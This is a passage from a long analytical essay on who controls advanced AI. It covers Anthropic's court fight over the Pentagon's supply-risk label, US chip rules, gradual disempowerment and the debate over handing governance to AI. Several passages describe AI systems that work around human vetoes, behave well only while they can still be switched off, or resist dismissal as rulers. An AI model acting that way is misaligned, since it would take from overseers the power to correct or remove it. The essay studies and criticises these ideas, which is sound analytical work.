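The appeals court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon and upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority did not require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". When Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote switch, the judges replied that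 it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't use old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it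 has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The court had not announced a decision by early December 2026. Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on those systems, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott.

### What each side could and couldn't do

Hegseth never obtained Claude without the two restrictions and never used the Defense Production Act. Anthropic kept its terms but lost the customer, and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. More than a hundred of its corporate customers asked it what the measures meant for them. Anthropic's refusal also did little to prevent the two uses it had restricted, unless its replacements enforce the limits that OpenAI claims to have. Preventing the military from using AI in a particular way takes a law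 or a refusal by every capable supplier.

The dispute is a good test of the idea that a government can become too dependent on a supplier to reject its terms. Michael admitted that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". Dispatches predicted that the administration would almost certainly have to back down because government systems depended so heavily on Claude, but it didn't. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Michael has every reason to make the switch sound easy, but even if it took a few months longer than he said, the Pentagon had shown that it could leave.

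The government could leave Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI sold models that were good enough. If Anthropic had been two years ahead of them, Hegseth's choice in February would have been much harder, and that is the situation Cotra worries about. The break was also less complete than it looked. In April, Anthropic offered Mythos, a model meant for defensive cybersecurity, only to vetted partners, and within days Amodei was discussing collaboration on it with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, started using it. So the government could do without Claude for much of its work, but apparently not without the most capable tool for defending its software.

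### The chip supply as a lever

A threat to cancel contracts works only on companies that want the government's business. Control over chips reaches further, even to companies in other countries. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China for several years, but Chinese companies could still use them remotely in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

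Unnamed sources told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026) that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If Moonshot went from a release every six months to one every twelve, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. Moonshot is already about three months behind the best closed models, so an extra three months would roughly double the lag. The real effect could be larger, because a company with fewer chips would probably also train weaker models.

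That is considerable power over a foreign company. Still, Moonshot came that close to the frontier despite the earlier controls, and nobody has had time to measure the new rule's effect. The rule is also weak evidence of whether Washington could restrain its own frontier companies. It restricts chip sellers and data-centre owners, but for Anthropic and OpenAI it mostly slows a competitor, and Amodei has long argued for chip controls. With a suitable law, officials who can refuse a licence for a data centre in Malaysia could also refuse one for a data centre in Texas, though they would find that harder to do to companies whose success they are counting on.

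Most governments have much less power over AI companies. The European Union can fine them under its AI Act or restrict their access to a large market, but a small country has no frontier AI company headquarters to search and no chip factory to regulate. The argument therefore applies mostly to the United States and China, and other countries depend on how those two use their power.

### If a government takes the companies over

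Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that it might be better if building artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) were a government project. The Strategist quotes this with some approval. The Pentagon's position is that companies make AI and the state decides how to use it. The Strategist considers this defensible for now, but argues that governments will need to be more than customers and occasional regulators once AI is essential to security and civil life.

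A takeover could happen without any change of ownership. It might begin with contracts that require suppliers to permit every lawful use, which Hegseth ordered for all the Pentagon's AI purchases in January 2026. If a company refused, officials could compel it, as he threatened to do with Anthropic. The appeals court's reasoning also suggests where this could lead. If the military can't rely on a model because its maker keeps training new versions, officials have a reason to supervise the training, and whoever supervises the training can influence whom the model obeys. The executive might also start to decide which models the public may use. By then it would hardly matter who owned the shares. (Public ownership that a legislature plans and oversees is a different proposal.)

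Trump and Hegseth argued that their side of the dispute was the democratic one, because voters choose the commander-in-chief and nobody elected Anthropic. The argument has force, and Amodei acknowledged in his public refusal that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But winning an election doesn't entitle a president to do whatever he wants. Congress decides what is lawful and what to fund, judges can declare an order illegal, and both rely on officials to carry out their decisions.

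Obedient AI could let a president do without many of those officials, just as it could let a chief executive do without engineers who might refuse orders. If AI agents ran an illegal surveillance programme and obeyed only the president, a congressional committee might never hear of it. A judge who found out could order the programme to stop, but would need somebody willing and able to switch it off.

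Officials can be too quick to obey a president. On 27 February, agencies began acting on Trump's post within hours, before anyone had completed the formal steps the law requires. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". But when Lin suspended the measures a month later, the government complied with that order too, and continued to do so for more than five months. Officials who follow a president's instructions too readily may still follow a judge's, whereas a model trained to obey only the president would not.

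Amodei gave a similar reason for not wanting to hand Anthropic's technology to the US government. In a CBS interview quoted in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026), he worried that one government could abuse it "just as easily as a single company could". He would consider some kind of oversight or joint governance by several elected governments, which he said would take years.

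Lovely points out that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027, so the most important decisions would be made before democratic institutions had a say. Lovely also doubts that Amodei would ever fully subordinate himself to any government or group of governments. That doubt is reasonable, because a chief executive who concludes that no existing government is fit to take over keeps control. But Lin's findings support Amodei's worry, whatever his motives, because officials of an elected government had used national security powers to punish a critic without any help from obedient AI.

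### What governments need from the companies

Governments also want things from AI companies that are hard to take by force, including expertise. In his memorandum, Michael warned of hidden "backdoors" without describing how they would work, and the government's lawyers later abandoned the idea that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model. Lin took this as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. It may also mean that the officials judging the risk didn't understand the technology, in which case they would struggle to supervise a training run. The government's tools also lag behind. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work at home with a personal Claude subscription could accomplish as much as four hours on government systems, partly because those systems didn't let users build agents.

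Another is economic growth. The biggest cloud companies' infrastructure spending pays for a lot of construction and equipment, and few governments would want to halt it shortly before an election. Politicians seem to recognise how much they need these companies. Lovely notes that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat at the same table as the G7 leaders when they met in June.

An AI company's staff give it some protection against government seizure. A government could quickly take over the offices and copy the models, but the researchers could resign, and a model that nobody improves soon falls behind. This protection will weaken as AI does more of the research, because seizing the models would then mean seizing much of the workforce too. The progress that Cotra thinks could let a company overpower a state would therefore also make the company more tempting to seize.

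### What would settle the question

A more decisive test than any so far would be a government ordering a leading AI company to stop something the company badly wanted to do, such as a training run or the internal use of a new model, while a rival carried on. The Pentagon dispute wasn't such a test, because Hegseth tried to make Anthropic permit something, failed, and took his business elsewhere. The chip rule comes closer, but the American firms it restrains sell and rent out chips, and Moonshot is a foreign company. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't qualify either, because the companies' commitments are voluntary.

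If a company obeyed such an order even though it did the company real harm, the argument that companies will set the terms would look much weaker. That argument would look stronger if officials withdrew the order because they needed the company's help, say against a wave of cyberattacks. Even a successful order would show only that the government was stronger than the company. Whether the public had gained any control would also depend on whether Congress had authorised the order, whether a court could overturn it, and whether the people and machines carrying it out would obey the court.

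## The argument that control is lost without anyone taking it

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025 and later turned it into a conference paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that AI could cause people to lose their influence without anyone seizing it, whereas those who expect companies or governments to prevail assume that somebody will hold the power. Kulveit and his colleagues think economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they couldn't function without people. Employers needed workers, governments needed taxpayers, and songs and religions needed someone to pass them on. If AI can do all this better and more cheaply, institutions can keep growing without looking after anyone.

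### A state that lives on AI profits

In a hypothetical country, the government raises 100 billion a year, 80 billion from people's wages and spending and 20 billion from company profits. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. The government now raises 200 billion a year, 20 billion from wages and spending and 180 billion from the profits of firms that run AI. It pays every citizen an income, and most are richer than before.

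These hypothetical figures show how the citizens' bargaining position has changed. At the start, a strike that wiped out half of people's wages and spending for a year would have cost the treasury 40% of its revenue. Twenty years later, the same strike would cost it 5%. A finance minister would now worry less about angry workers and more about anything that might slow down the data centres.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a country to a "rentier state", which relies on oil income and so has little reason to look after its people. The paper claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich by world standards. Saudi Arabia is the closer match to the imagined country, because its government spends heavily on its citizens and they can't vote it out. Norway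 is a counterexample, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so its history doesn't show what happens when a state doesn't need their work or taxes.

The paper proposes that governments tax AI use now, before they lose the incentive to share the proceeds. That would protect people's incomes, but it would also make the treasury depend on AI revenue. Any minister who wanted to slow AI down would first have to find another way to fund everyone's payments.

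### How one loss speeds up the next

In the economy, people lose their wages first and then their say in what firms build and buy, because a firm that waits for a manager's approval is slower than one that doesn't. Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that, at every level, those who cede more to AI beat those who cede less, and that each concession gives away more control over real resources.

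The state can then replace its clerks, its tax inspectors and eventually its soldiers with AI, so it needs people's cooperation as little as it needs their taxes. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarizes this part of the argument as leading to an effective bureaucracy run by AI, in which citizens have no real way to take part. Kulveit and colleagues also assume that security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolution.

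The argument also covers culture. In the past, a belief that led its followers to stop working or eating died out with them. If AI grows the food and produces most of the news, songs and conversation, a belief that harms people could keep spreading, because harm to people would no longer damage the economy.

Citizens might try to use one of these systems to repair another. Suppose voters in the imagined country want a law that reserves certain jobs for people. The treasury warns that the law would cut its revenue, and the AI firms spend part of their profits lobbying against it. Most voters follow the debate through AI-written news from companies that would lose money if the law passed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that pressures on each system spread to the others like this, making the process hard to resist. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*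 (2026) adds that governments respond to visible collapses. They would send emergency relief to a town that had lost its main employer but overlook the slow decline in everyone's economic role.

### Why obedient AI isn't enough

Every AI system in the imagined country follows its instructions. Firms use their models to increase profit for their shareholders, the treasury uses its model to protect revenue, as the minister asked, and the broadcaster uses its model to hold viewers' attention. None of the firms wants to rule, and the scenario doesn't require the government to depend on any one supplier. Each instruction is lawful and fairly sensible, but together they produce a country that could function without its citizens, and more obedient models would produce it sooner.

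A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* objects that gradual disempowerment is exactly the sort of problem that "corrigibility" would solve. A corrigible AI system lets people correct it and, in demanding versions of the idea, helps them see what needs correcting. But people may be able to make a correction and still find it too expensive. Even if every model in the imagined country had a working off switch, using all the switches would remove 90% of the government's revenue. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* describes eight routes to a permanent loss of control that remain open even if people know how to build AI that they can always shut down, and have superhuman advisers that aren't scheming against them. Some of these routes depend on what the people who can shut the AI down choose to do.

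### One delegation at a time

Inside an institution, the same loss can happen through a series of small decisions to delegate work. Suppose the finance ministry starts using AI to forecast revenue because its forecasts are better. A few years later the AI drafts the budget too, since officials were mostly copying its numbers. The draft grows to several thousand pages, so the parliamentary committee that examines it uses AI to summarise it. An official can reject a forecast, the minister can turn down a proposed saving, and the committee can amend a budget. But nobody is asked to decide whether parliament should still be able to write a budget without AI, so nobody gets the chance to object to losing that ability.

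*The Decision No One Authored* gives a smaller example. A recruiter reviews an AI system's ranking of job applicants, can override it at any point, and signs off on each decision, so the firm can name the person responsible. But the recruiter has accepted a definition of merit drawn from data they never examined, and it is unclear whether anyone decided what the firm should look for.

The law article *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026) goes much further, arguing that AI cuts decision-making short and isolates the people inside an institution, so that deploying it "immediately gives that institution a half-life". That is too sweeping, because institutions delegate all the time and many survive. Spinellis, in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, points out that pilots routinely hand well-defined phases of a flight to the autopilot. He contrasts this with Barings, the British bank that collapsed in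 1995 after its trader Nick Leeson hid huge losses. Leeson effectively controlled both the trading and the office that processed the trades. The inquiry found that managers had failed to understand what they had delegated, but it didn't blame delegation itself.

Delegation can be safe if the person delegating understands the work and somebody independent checks it. Barings' managers could have met both conditions with a little effort. The finance ministry would find it harder, because it delegates to a system that is better at the work than its own staff, and the committee checks the result with a similar system. Even so, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that dependence need not end in disempowerment. By the paper's definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. If the ministry could train a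 new budget office within two years, it would still have a realistic way to regain its influence.

### Does everyone lose, or everyone but a few?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts that all humans would lose control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people would stop earning wages, but points out that the income from AI's work would go to the owners of capital, who are people. The podcast host Rob Wiblin put a similar objection to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Davidson adds that ministers and chief executives would keep their formal powers and could order AI to protect their interests. He therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group. He guesses that a loss of control by all humans, despite well-aligned AI, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This estimate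 comes from what he calls rough notes, written after a couple of days with Kulveit's paper.

Ownership can become a formality. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no say in how the government spends the money. Shareholders who let AI run their firms, choose their investments and advise them how to vote might end up in a similar position.

Davidson's correction matters less for democratic control than it might seem, because he agrees that competition and markets could take influence away from most people without anyone planning it. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with him, makes the same point in an interview that Qureshi summarises, and adds that economic losses and a weaker public understanding of the world would reinforce each other. The dispute is mainly about whether a few hundred powerful people would keep control at the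 end, and an ordinary voter in the imagined country would lose it in either case.

"Disempowerment" can also mean losses of very different severity, and Bales (2024) separates three in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. People suffer domination when someone has illegitimate power over them, incapacitation when they can no longer build a good daily life, and disenfranchisement when humanity as a whole loses its influence over the course of civilisation. The imagined country's citizens live comfortably, so they are not incapacitated. If the government could stop their payments at will, it would dominate them. Humanity would be disenfranchised, in Bales's sense, only if the ministers and owners had become figureheads too, because a dictator is still a human in charge.

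Bales then asks what AI would have to be like to cause each of these. A highly capable AI that ran armies and economies could fairly easily gain the ability to dominate people. It would be less likely to use that ability, because it would have to be strong enough to overpower people, still have something to gain from their work or fear from their resistance, and be better served by force than by trade. Large-scale incapacitation or disenfranchisement would mostly require AI with goals so vast and open-ended that it competed for nearly all resources. Bales considers the case for expecting such AI speculative.

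He analyses AI that actively seizes power and deliberately sets aside the slow route. In footnotes he allows that many systems with modest goals might together have the same effect, much as locusts strip an area of vegetation. Kulveit and colleagues have something like this in mind, so doubts about an AI takeover don't refute their argument. But the distinctions limit what the evidence can support. Finding that people had lost bargaining power would not show that humanity was about to lose its influence over civilisation.

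### Votes without bargaining power

A natural objection is that voters' power comes from the law. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians fear losing their votes. Citizens of the imagined country could elect a party that promised to slow AI down, and the old government would have to leave office.

Whether citizens lost control would depend on who enforced the law. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, suggests that power has historically belonged to people with weapons, group solidarity and the ability to coordinate. If so, losing their jobs would weaken citizens less than Kulveit and colleagues fear, and the greater danger would come when AI replaced the people in the army and police. Pensioners have political influence without working, but their example doesn't settle the matter, because they live in countries that still need their children as workers and soldiers.

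The history of the British monarchy supports both sides. The King still has to approve every law, but no monarch has refused since 1708, so legal authority can outlast real power by centuries. But the monarchy lost its power partly by force. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded in 1649.

Jedlička expects conflict over AI too. He objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and portray the public as passive. He points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths, which makes a smooth worldwide loss of control less plausible. The criticism is fair, but the writers had leverage because the studios needed scripts. Resistance is therefore most likely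 to work early. In the imagined country, an early strike would still cost the treasury 40% of its revenue, but a strike held once the loss of control was obvious might cost it only 5%.

### Would people notice in time?

Davidson thinks that people would have time to respond because the process is slow, and that truthful AI advisers could warn them. Only a few countries and companies would have to coordinate, and their repeated dealings would make cooperation easier to sustain.

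*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues for pessimism. People can in principle recognise that they have lost a job or a vote, but culture shapes what they want. If AI gradually changed their preferences, they might never feel they had lost anything, and they would have no reason to protest.

The best measurements so far concern individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude without exposing users' identities. They looked for conversations that might disempower users by leading them to believe something false, adopt value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so relying on satellite navigation isn't disempowering. Asking AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear a forest might be, if the comment misstates the person's view.

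The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Users gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average.

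That last finding weakens the hope that truthful AI advisers will protect people, because people may prefer untruthful ones. Davidson describes such a future in his attempt at the strongest version of the argument he criticises. In it, honest AI is on sale, but most people choose models that play down the risks. Yet some of the users Sharma and colleagues studied sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The study examined single conversations, so it can't show whether a whole society would come to feel the same regret. Two of its four authors work for Anthropic, and the other two helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

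### If competition could be restrained

Kulveit and colleagues expect that decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people with AI will eventually lose out to those who don't. A law can remove much of this pressure within one country by applying to every firm at once. The pressure between countries depends a lot on how much a country would give up by being cautious.

Suppose two countries start with equal economies, and the cautious one grows by 2% a year. If the other grows by 5%, its economy will be about 1.8 times as large after twenty years. Many countries live safely beside neighbours with a much larger economic advantage. If the other grows by 20%, its economy will be about 26 times as large, and the cautious country may no longer be able to defend itself. The argument therefore holds only if AI produces very rapid growth or the countries are in a military rivalry where even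 a small disadvantage is dangerous. An agreement among the few leading countries would weaken the argument considerably.

Restraining competition might still not be enough. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system with no rivals, even one whose goal really is human welfare, could leave people with authority in form only. When people overrule such a system, they may delay something it calculates would benefit them. It therefore has a reason to make their vetoes rarer or less effective, and doing so barely reduces welfare as the system measures it. Many researchers would call an AI system misaligned if it worked around its overseers, whatever its goal, so this is partly the older worry about AI that resists control. But a government could make the same mistake without the AI's help if it judged the system only by how well off people were and ignored the loss of their power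 to overrule it.

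## The case for letting AI take over decisions

Some people who build AI regard a benevolent AI that runs everything, with humans keeping a veto in name only, as one of the better outcomes available. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected AI to rule everyone permanently. The employee didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. He thought it "much better than what I actually fear most", which was that everyone might die.

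A handover is the deliberate transfer of authority over society's direction from people to AI, whereas gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone choosing it. Supporters of a handover want people to survive and live well, unlike a smaller group who would accept human extinction if something better replaced humanity.

Estimates of how many people support a handover are rough. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports one, with a higher share inside the AI companies. This is one writer's estimate, not a survey result, and Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks earlier. Williams considers the view mainstream in effective altruism, a movement with a lot of influence at Anthropic and in AI safety research, but extremely unpopular with the general public.

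### When human judgment costs lives

The simplest argument for handing decisions to AI starts with cars. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that its proponents think people should drive far less, if at all, once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. If a country's drivers killed 10,000 people a year and AI would kill 2,000 on the same roads, keeping human drivers would mean 8,000 more deaths a year.

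Having a person supervise the AI may not help. If a system makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 diagnoses, and a doctor overrules it 30 times, correcting 5 mistakes but adding 25 new ones, patients receive 30 wrong diagnoses instead of 10.

Proponents extend this reasoning to curing diseases and preventing disasters. If AI can demonstrably do these things better than any person, they argue, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Someone can hold this view without disliking democracy, because it only requires believing that keeping humans in control doesn't justify letting people die.

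### Who would be in charge otherwise

A hospital could automate its diagnoses without giving AI any authority over society. The case for giving AI that authority therefore also relies on fear of what people would do with superintelligence.

An obedient superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever commanded it, such as a chief executive or a president. *AI-Enabled Coups* explains that neither would need much cooperation from other people. Voters might elect a decent president and then, four years later, a tyrant who never left office. An AI with good values and authority of its own could refuse the tyrant's orders, so handing decisions over to it would be a way to keep this power out of human hands.

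Even without a tyrant, human control might be unstable. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as "roon", who says it is easy to oppose a handover in principle. In roon's view, betting on machines has been the best predictor of success for decades, and organisations end up handing more of their operations to AI whatever their original goal was. The same competitive pressure drives gradual disempowerment. A supporter of handover can argue that if AI will end up in charge anyway, people should choose carefully which AI while they still can.

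For the argument to work, AI only has to be a less dangerous ruler than the people who would otherwise command it.

### Five forms of handover

In his essay *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo calls the most prominent intellectual in Silicon Valley, distinguishes five forms of handover: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

The first four names suggest familiar ways of organising power. Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded the Turkish republic, and its army later overthrew several elected governments in the name of his principles. On that model, a Kemalist AI would leave everyday politics to people and step in if they broke the fundamental rules. President Claude suggests an AI holding an existing office, with its powers and perhaps its limits. A parliament of angels would presumably divide authority among several good AI systems.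 Political philosophers use "night-watchman state" for a government that prevents violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves people alone.

On this reading, the forms differ in how much the AI decides and how easily people could dismiss it. An AI with a narrow job, such as a night watchman, isn't necessarily easier to dismiss than one with broad powers, such as a president who can lose an election. The night watchman has to be stronger than anyone who might attack it, including a majority of voters who want to be rid of it. Turkish voters had the same difficulty removing their generals.

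God is the most extreme form, because the AI has no fixed job and no term of office. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. He asks why people shouldn't prompt it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks, but isn't certain, that he favours this form.

### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

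Teslo finds the most concrete account of a handover in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but action by the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers believe that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to prepare.

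Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, explained in an interview how this would work (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres, which countries could declare to each other and open to inspection. A secret project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the declared ones. In the mid-2030s, development would pause at AI that outperforms the top human experts but is not yet superintelligent. Life would still change very quickly, because the economy would already be growing by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033.

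These checks control how fast anyone can build superintelligence. They would give people ten more years to decide what authority it should have, if any, and to find ways of testing it. But inspectors who find a hidden data centre might not be able to tell whether the AI inside would govern well, or to remove it from power if it governed badly.

Its authors estimate that the plan, or something like it, has only a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments follow it, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He defends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse. Alexander's essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the scenario a wish list and a positive vision, which suggests how bad its supporters expect the other outcomes to be.

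### Whether anyone could verify a good ruler

For the most extreme form, Alexander requires that people first determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone ever could. It also matters who has to be satisfied, because the employees of the company that built the AI would know most about it, and everyone else would have to take their word or rely on outsiders the company had let in.

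Safety statistics for self-driving cars come from millions of ordinary journeys. When a car crashes, engineers can find the fault and correct it in the others. A country can't collect similar statistics about being ruled by superintelligence, because the first full trial would be the handover itself. An AI that secretly wanted power would have good reason to behave well while people could switch it off, so years of excellent advice would be only weak evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't.

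Even an AI that passed every test honestly could become a bad ruler as people's values changed. In 1840, most respectable people in nearly every country believed that women should not vote. A ruler that faithfully applied the values of 1840 forever would have passed an alignment test written at the time, but it would have harmed later generations of women by denying them the vote.

### What it would cost to be wrong

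A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether a country can reverse a decision to let an AI rule. Suppose that, compared with the present government, a good AI ruler would make the country better off by 1 unit a year, and a bad one would make it worse off by 10. The country is planning for the next fifty years and is 90% sure that the AI is good.

If the handover is irreversible, the expected gain is 45 units (90% of 50) and the expected loss is 50 units (10% of 500), so the country should refuse. If the country could dismiss a bad ruler after two years, the expected loss would fall to 2 units, far less than the expected gain. The country would need to be about 91% sure that the AI would rule well to accept the irreversible handover, but only about 29% sure to accept the reversible one.

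However, it is a lot to assume that the ruler could be dismissed after two years. A bad ruler would do its best to prevent its dismissal, and a good one might too if it expected people to suffer without it, which is the problem *The Veto Variable* describes. Someone would also have to be ready to take over, and the old ministries might not be after two years of idleness.

A supporter of handover could object that the example assumes the country's present government would continue if people stayed in charge. Suppose that leaving people in command of superintelligence carries a 20% chance of a human tyranny just as bad as the bad AI. Keeping people in charge then has an expected loss of 100 units, and the country should accept even an irreversible handover if it is more than about 73% sure the AI is trustworthy. Two people who agree on how trustworthy the AI is could still disagree about the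 handover because one is more afraid of human rulers.

### Better judgment and the right to rule

The example treats the country as a single person weighing a risk, but some of its people would refuse the bargain at any odds. Teslo finds it difficult to see how most of humanity would consent to a handover, or what democracy would mean afterwards. People might be comfortable, but they would no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. Teslo also sees no satisfying answer to how people would remain useful to one another.

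Governments could ask for consent in a referendum. But if the handover were irreversible, the vote would bind people who opposed it and people not yet born, much like the vote to publish a model's weights. A mandate that voters had to renew every few years would answer this objection, as long as they could still run the country after voting no. President Claude might be acceptable on those terms. They would rule out God, which could not arrange the world as it sees fit if it needed voters' permission to continue.

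The belief that the wisest should rule is much older than AI. Plato compared democracy to a ship whose sailors quarrel over the helm although none of them has learned to navigate. One common answer is that navigators know how to reach a port, while the passengers decide which one. Self-driving cars fit this answer rather well, because the car steers and brakes but a person still chooses the destination.

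Better judgment does sometimes justify overruling people. Drunk drivers lose their licences because they endanger other people's lives, and a country could reasonably ban human driving for the same reason. But the legislature would impose that ban, and a later legislature could lift it. Saving lives is a good argument to put to legislators, but it doesn't entitle the car's manufacturer, or the car, to decide for them.

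Amodei made a similar argument in November 2026, while defending himself against the suggestion that he wanted to hand control to AI. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He argued that even if a central authority could make decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination.

### The dispute over Anthropic

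On 25 November, Mills reported in Axios that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep control. Executives at other companies had recently spoken against a handover. OpenAI's Dean Ball had called support for it a "silent consensus", but the alignment researcher Jan Leike rejected that description.

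Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase is ambiguous, since a god in a box is presumably controlled by whoever holds the box. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Much of the report concerned Amodei's past remarks. In February he had told *The New York Times* that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives and safety are at stake. The same month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In a 2024 discussion of research, he had said that AI systems would become the leaders and order humans around, meaning that AI might take the professor's place and direct the people who now work as graduate students. The Straits Times'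 *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) repeats the 2024 remark without this context.

Most of these remarks are about particular kinds of work, and Mills also reports Amodei's view that people will often want to "stay in charge" of a decision that AI would make better, which is nearly the opposite of the argument from self-driving cars. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to discount because it concerns who gets what, and deciding that is a large part of what governments do. It describes one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps with a method derived from human values.

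Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*), but had mixed views on automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thought that giving AI more freedom in such work was clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). But he also thought companies might have to slow or stop some uses to limit job losses, or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI by itself.

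Not everyone accepted this. Axios stood by its reporting. Williams argues that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks or say where the limits on AI building AI should be. Lovely objects that a company trying to replace people with machines can't be taking a democratic approach, whatever its chief executive thinks of handovers.

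Mowshowitz, who often criticises AI companies, was more sympathetic. He found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements and thought the Axios framing uncharitable, since everyone who has AI write code already lets it make some decisions. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a 2023 slide, which he doubted had gone through full corporate approval.

Mills's report about the staff and Amodei's denial could both be true, since a chief executive can oppose a handover that some of his employees expect. His post is poor evidence of what they think. Their views also matter, because they train the model and would help judge whether it was fit for more authority.

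### When a task becomes governing

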